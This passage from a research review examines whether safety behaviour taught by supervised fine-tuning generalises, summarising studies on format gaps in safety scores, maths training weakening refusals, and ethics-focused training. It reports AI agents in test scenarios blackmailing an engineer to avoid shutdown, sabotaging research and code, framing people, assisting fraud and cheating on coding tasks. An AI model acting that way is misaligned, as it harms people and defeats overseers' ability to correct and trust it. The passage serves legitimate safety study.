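Researchers who blame the data have shown that the SFT loss can produce broad transfer. But in their most successful experiments, the answers had been judged before imitation began. A program had discarded solutions with wrong results in the 14-billion-parameter experiments, and the best data in the experiments by Hou and colleagues came from a model trained with RL.

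Filtering adds a judgement of quality that the loss lacks, but it doesn't guarantee transfer. Huan and colleagues also kept only correct solutions, using the same teacher and base model, and still saw large drops in performance. The different outcomes are more likely due to the length of training than to the filter.

Data from an RL-trained model reflects more judgement than a filter can supply. RL compared that model's attempts and made the successful ones more likely, and SFT then copied the result. This shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through RL, as experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues also showed. It isn't evidence that SFT could replace RL, because repeating the process would require running RL first.

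The gain from training on wrong answers seems to contradict this, because Hou and colleagues did not mark them as wrong. They suggest the answers helped because most of the reasoning in them was sound. Two models judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones, the average hardly changed, from 43.7 to 43.4, so knowing whether each final answer was correct was apparently of little use here.

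But the wrong answers in the best data also came mostly from the RL-trained model. If Hou and colleagues had sampled answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and kept them all, the first updates would have cancelled out on average, by the proof in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Answers from the RL-trained copy show patterns that RL has reinforced, even when the final result is wrong, so they still contain some information about what RL rewarded.

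The wrong answers are therefore evidence against the view that SFT needs a verdict on every example, but they are consistent with the view that judgement has to come from somewhere.

### Experiments that could separate the two views

RL differs from ordinary SFT in where the answers come from and in how much weight each answer gets. Most of the comparisons above change both at once.

Researchers could separate them by saving every answer from an RL run, in order, along with its reward. They would then train fresh copies of the base model on those same answers, with the same number of updates, and change only the weights:

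- one copy would imitate every answer;
- another would imitate only the right ones;
- a third would use RL's weights, which make wrong answers less likely.

If the second copy transferred as well as the third, the ordinary loss would be good enough for filtered data, without penalising wrong answers. If the third did clearly better, the objective would be partly at fault. The first copy would show how much the per-answer verdicts matter when the answers come from a model that is still improving.

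A second experiment would keep the SFT loss but vary the source of the answers, using a stronger teacher, the base model and an RL-trained copy of the base model. The same checker would filter all three sets, and each would supply the same number of answers. The base model's answers would be the most informative because the checker would have selected them but RL would not have influenced them. If SFT on these answers worked as well as SFT on the RL-trained model's answers, a checker and enough sampling would be sufficient to produce equally good training data without RL.

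Wu's reweighted loss needs a similar test, which would train on verified long reasoning for eight passes and measure performance outside mathematics. If its advantage disappeared on such data, that would suggest the loss had mainly been compensating for poor solutions.

All of these experiments would need several training runs per condition and a scoring method that doesn't depend on the format of the answers. Otherwise, another score like the 1.1% on MMLU-Pro could decide the outcome.

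The first experiment is also limited because the saved answers become less like each copy's own as the copy changes, so the data stop being on-policy. Researchers could have each copy write new answers after every update and imitate the right ones, but that is RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Comparing SFT with RL would then no longer separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data.

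## Does safe behaviour taught by example hold in unfamiliar situations?

Developers often use SFT to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer sensitive ones carefully. Both complaints about SFT apply here. Training makes the demonstrated refusal more likely, but the example doesn't show what would make another reply dangerous. The harmful requests in training may also be too similar to prepare the model for unfamiliar ones.

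Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a blunt question in a chat, and the reference answer is always "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." One model might learn to refuse because the request is harmful, and another because it is phrased like the training prompts. Both would have the same training loss, but the second might comply with a harmful request that comes up during an office task, and refuse a harmless question that merely sounds alarming.

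*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that safety training assumes good behaviour will carry over from training to real situations. It also assumes, though this gets less attention, that good behaviour will carry over when developers connect the model to software that lets it act.

### Writing a safe answer and choosing one

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that wrote safe answers could also recognise them. They gave 14 chat models the same questions in two forms. In the open form, the model answered freely and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was safe. In the multiple-choice form, the model chose between a safe reply and a harmful one. The questions covered fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue, and the scores imply there were 75.

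The models did much worse at choosing. They might simply have been weak at multiple choice, so the researchers also asked 100 science questions in both forms:

| Model | Science, multiple choice | Science, open | Safety, multiple choice | Safety, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude | 89% | 96% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen-14B | 86% | 88% | 69% | 99% |
| InternLM-7B | 78% | 60% | 57% | 92% |
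| ChatGLM2-6B | 71% | 66% | 17% | 85% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 65% | 82% | 20% | 97% |
| MOSS-SFT | 52% | 58% | 11% | 95% |
| Average of all 14 | 75% | 81% | 51% | 95% |

On average, the models scored about 5 points lower on multiple-choice questions than on open questions in science, and 44 points lower in safety. The contrast is clearest in ChatGLM2, which did better on multiple-choice than on open questions in science. MOSS-SFT, whose safety training consisted only of SFT, had the lowest safety score, which Wang and colleagues take as further support for their explanation. But it also did worst on the multiple-choice science questions.

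The two tests also had different scoring rules. On the safety test, the researchers swapped the order of the options and counted a question as passed only if the model chose correctly every time. They don't describe such a rule for the science test. If a model chose correctly 75% of the time in each of two orders, and its errors in the two were unrelated, it would pass only 56% of the questions. A model that always picked the first option would pass none. The stricter rule could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

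In a second experiment, which is more informative about SFT, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models, ChatGLM2 and MOSS-SFT, on the safe replies to the test's open questions. Both then answered every open question safely, but on multiple choice ChatGLM2 rose only from 17% to 29% and MOSS-SFT fell from 11% to 7%. Learning to write the safe reply to a question hardly helped the models choose that same reply from a pair.

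Training on multiple-choice questions worked much better. The researchers built these from a separate set of more than 900 safety questions and fine-tuned five models to give the correct option. Afterwards, nearly all of them handled about 80% or more of the test questions safely in both forms. As with the ethics labels in Askell's experiments, SFT can teach a judgement when the reference answer is a judgement. The training also gave the models practice with the multiple-choice format, so the result doesn't show how they would do in a third format.

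These models are long out of date, and the larger ones in each family already did better than the smaller ones. The study is most useful as an early demonstration that a model's safety score in one format can be a poor predictor of its score in another.

### Harmful compliance after training on mathematics

Training on data unrelated to safety can also make models less safe. The mathematics training in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* improved reasoning in other subjects but also made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

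The researchers tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each response for harmfulness, and only a score of 5 counted as a failure. For Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B, the failure rate rose substantially after training on mathematics solutions with long reasoning. It rose much less after training on the same problems and solutions without the reasoning, so the mathematical content can't be the main cause.

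Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they tended to begin with warnings, talk themselves into helping on grounds such as "for educational purposes", and then provide harmful details with caveats. A program that searched for this kind of rationalising found it in the following share of responses:

| Training | Responses with rationalising |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.3% |
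| Mathematics without the reasoning | 31.0% |
| Mathematics with the reasoning | 67.3% |

The researchers suggest that long reasoning teaches a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that the model then treats its own refusal as another obstacle. If they are right, the model becomes less safe because this habit generalises successfully to refusals.

The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Across checkpoints of the models trained with reasoning, rationalising and harmful compliance rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.979, but some other effect of training could have caused both. The program also has more chances to find a suspicious phrase in a longer response.

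The experiment started from base models, without the safety training that a developer would normally add, so it doesn't measure how much of that training would survive SFT. It does show that SFT can weaken refusals without any examples of harmful help. No training prompt contained a harmful request, so the loss didn't penalise changes in how the model responded to one.

### Training on the reasons as well

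Developers can try stating the standard for a safe reply instead of leaving the model to infer it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that inferring the standard from labelled examples alone takes a lot of data and leaves the model uncertain about borderline cases.

In OpenAI's method, a model answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy, reasoning about how the policy applies. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn the policy's content. Finally, they train the model with RL, using a reward model that is given the policy.

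OpenAI reports that teaching a model its safety policy generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety cases, and that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, including its general training in reasoning, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policy. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* makes a closer comparison and finds that models trained on refusals alone relied on superficial shortcuts, while models trained to reason from safety guidelines resisted unfamiliar attacks better.

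Some of Anthropic's earlier models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened largely because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of chats without tools. Most of that training was RL from human feedback, so the failure to carry over to unfamiliar situations wasn't unique to SFT.

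They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. They tested it on scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| SFT data | Size (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
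| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, yet the rate fell by only 7 points. Adding ethical reasoning to the replies lowered it much more. The advice data was the most efficient, although it was the least like the test. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma, and the model only has to explain what to do and why.

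The advice-trained model also had the best overall score in a broader audit of misconduct. Training on scenarios close to the test could lower the misconduct score on that test without improving conduct elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without removing it.

All the runs in the table used SFT, so changing the reference answers was enough to produce these gains. It is less clear that the ethical reasoning in those answers caused them. The plain examples were the model's own responses, filtered to remove misconduct. Since the model already behaved well 78% of the time, most of these examples showed it doing roughly what it would have done anyway, and SFT on such data changes a model little. To get replies with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions and removed those instructions before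 training, which also moved the replies further from the model's usual behaviour.

The advice data has a similar complication, because its last step probably improved the advice itself as well as the explanations. In that step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

A model that rarely misbehaves in known scenarios may still misbehave in new ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

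### A small test of reasons against examples

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same idea on a harmless habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that ended with the final result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The examples fit two rules equally well, to box every answer or to box only mathematical ones. In some runs, each training answer began with a sentence that settled the question:

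| Added to each training answer | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

Stating the rule made the habit carry over almost completely, even when the researchers left the boxed answers out of the loss and so never directly trained the model to write them. One reason is that a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers tends to box the answer that follows.

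The neutral sentence in the third row has nothing to do with boxes, yet it produced most of the same effect. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and the same 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. A fixed opening sentence may become a cue for the box, and the model may then write that opening on any subject. In any case, a gain from added explanations doesn't prove that the model used their content. Experiments like Anthropic's would benefit from a control with irrelevant text of equal length.

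The same researchers found that further SFT, even on harmless data, could erase good conduct taught by earlier SFT while leaving the model's abilities intact. They tested a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned to accept its own impermanence, which had reduced misconduct in scenarios like Anthropic's. Mixing ordinary answers written by Qwen into the safety training from the start preserved both the good conduct and the abilities, much as rehearsal did in InstructReplay.

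### Principles without demonstrations

Explaining the reasons for safe behaviour would be most valuable where developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour. Researchers have tested this with midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model is trained on documents about how an AI should behave.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained models on documents describing a charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned them on examples of five rules and tested the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules left out of fine-tuning 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents included examples of models following these rules, and the gains shrank when the researchers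 replaced those examples with descriptions.

In another experiment, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice in the fine-tuning examples. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit lowered that rate to 13%. When questioned in a chat, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

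This result is evidence against the idea that a stated principle will override imperfect examples. The ambiguous examples did not favour one motive over another, so a few clear ones could determine which motive the model learned. However, the setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of the leading developers.

Results from Anthropic and OpenAI conflict. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), a model similar to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and why they rejected the alternative. It did better on multiple-choice questions close to those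 documents, but on more realistic chat and agent tests it did about the same as a model trained on documents about AIs choosing badly.

OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs facing particular choices, while many of Anthropic's described the character Claude was meant to have. OpenAI also skipped safety training afterwards to isolate the documents' effect. Either difference might explain the conflict, and neither company has tested the other's method.

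### What examples can teach without reasons

Examples can teach more than the replies they contain. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 replies, all written from one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The replies gave no explanation and almost never named the belief.

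The researchers then used a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. They used likelihood ranking to find the model's choice, and analysed kinds of question absent from training, such as how the person copes, what they remember and why they think something happened. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

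Training on neutral replies didn't have this effect. Among replies of the right tone, the models favoured the trained belief, so they hadn't simply become more positive or negative. 44% to 88% of the shift remained when the researchers dropped the training instruction to act as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, or replaced it with a standard assistant instruction.

The models' behaviour also changed, which matters because likelihood rankings can mislead. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. The training examples contained no such questions.

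In safety training, a few hundred consistent examples can teach a model a general disposition, possibly a good one, but they can also spread a trait that the developers never noticed in their data. The trained models did not become more willing to help with harmful requests, and they still refused 94% to 100% of them.

Mixing in replies written from a second belief weakened the spread. Much of the spread also reflected a general shift towards certain sentiments, whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score under a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. A safe model has the harder task of distinguishing situations that call for caution from those that don't.

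Training that scores a model's own replies can also help good conduct carry over to unfamiliar situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with difficult conversations, each with its own criteria for traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary RL, this model did better on 44 of 53 unfamiliar tests of safety and related conduct and significantly worse on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

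When all of the new conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including one for cheating on impossible coding tasks. The scoring criteria described what a good reply should do and which failures to avoid, so training included a judgement of each reply's quality, which copying an example refusal does not. But the study had no model trained by SFT on good replies to the same conversations, so it doesn't show how well the same behaviour would have generalised if taught by imitation.
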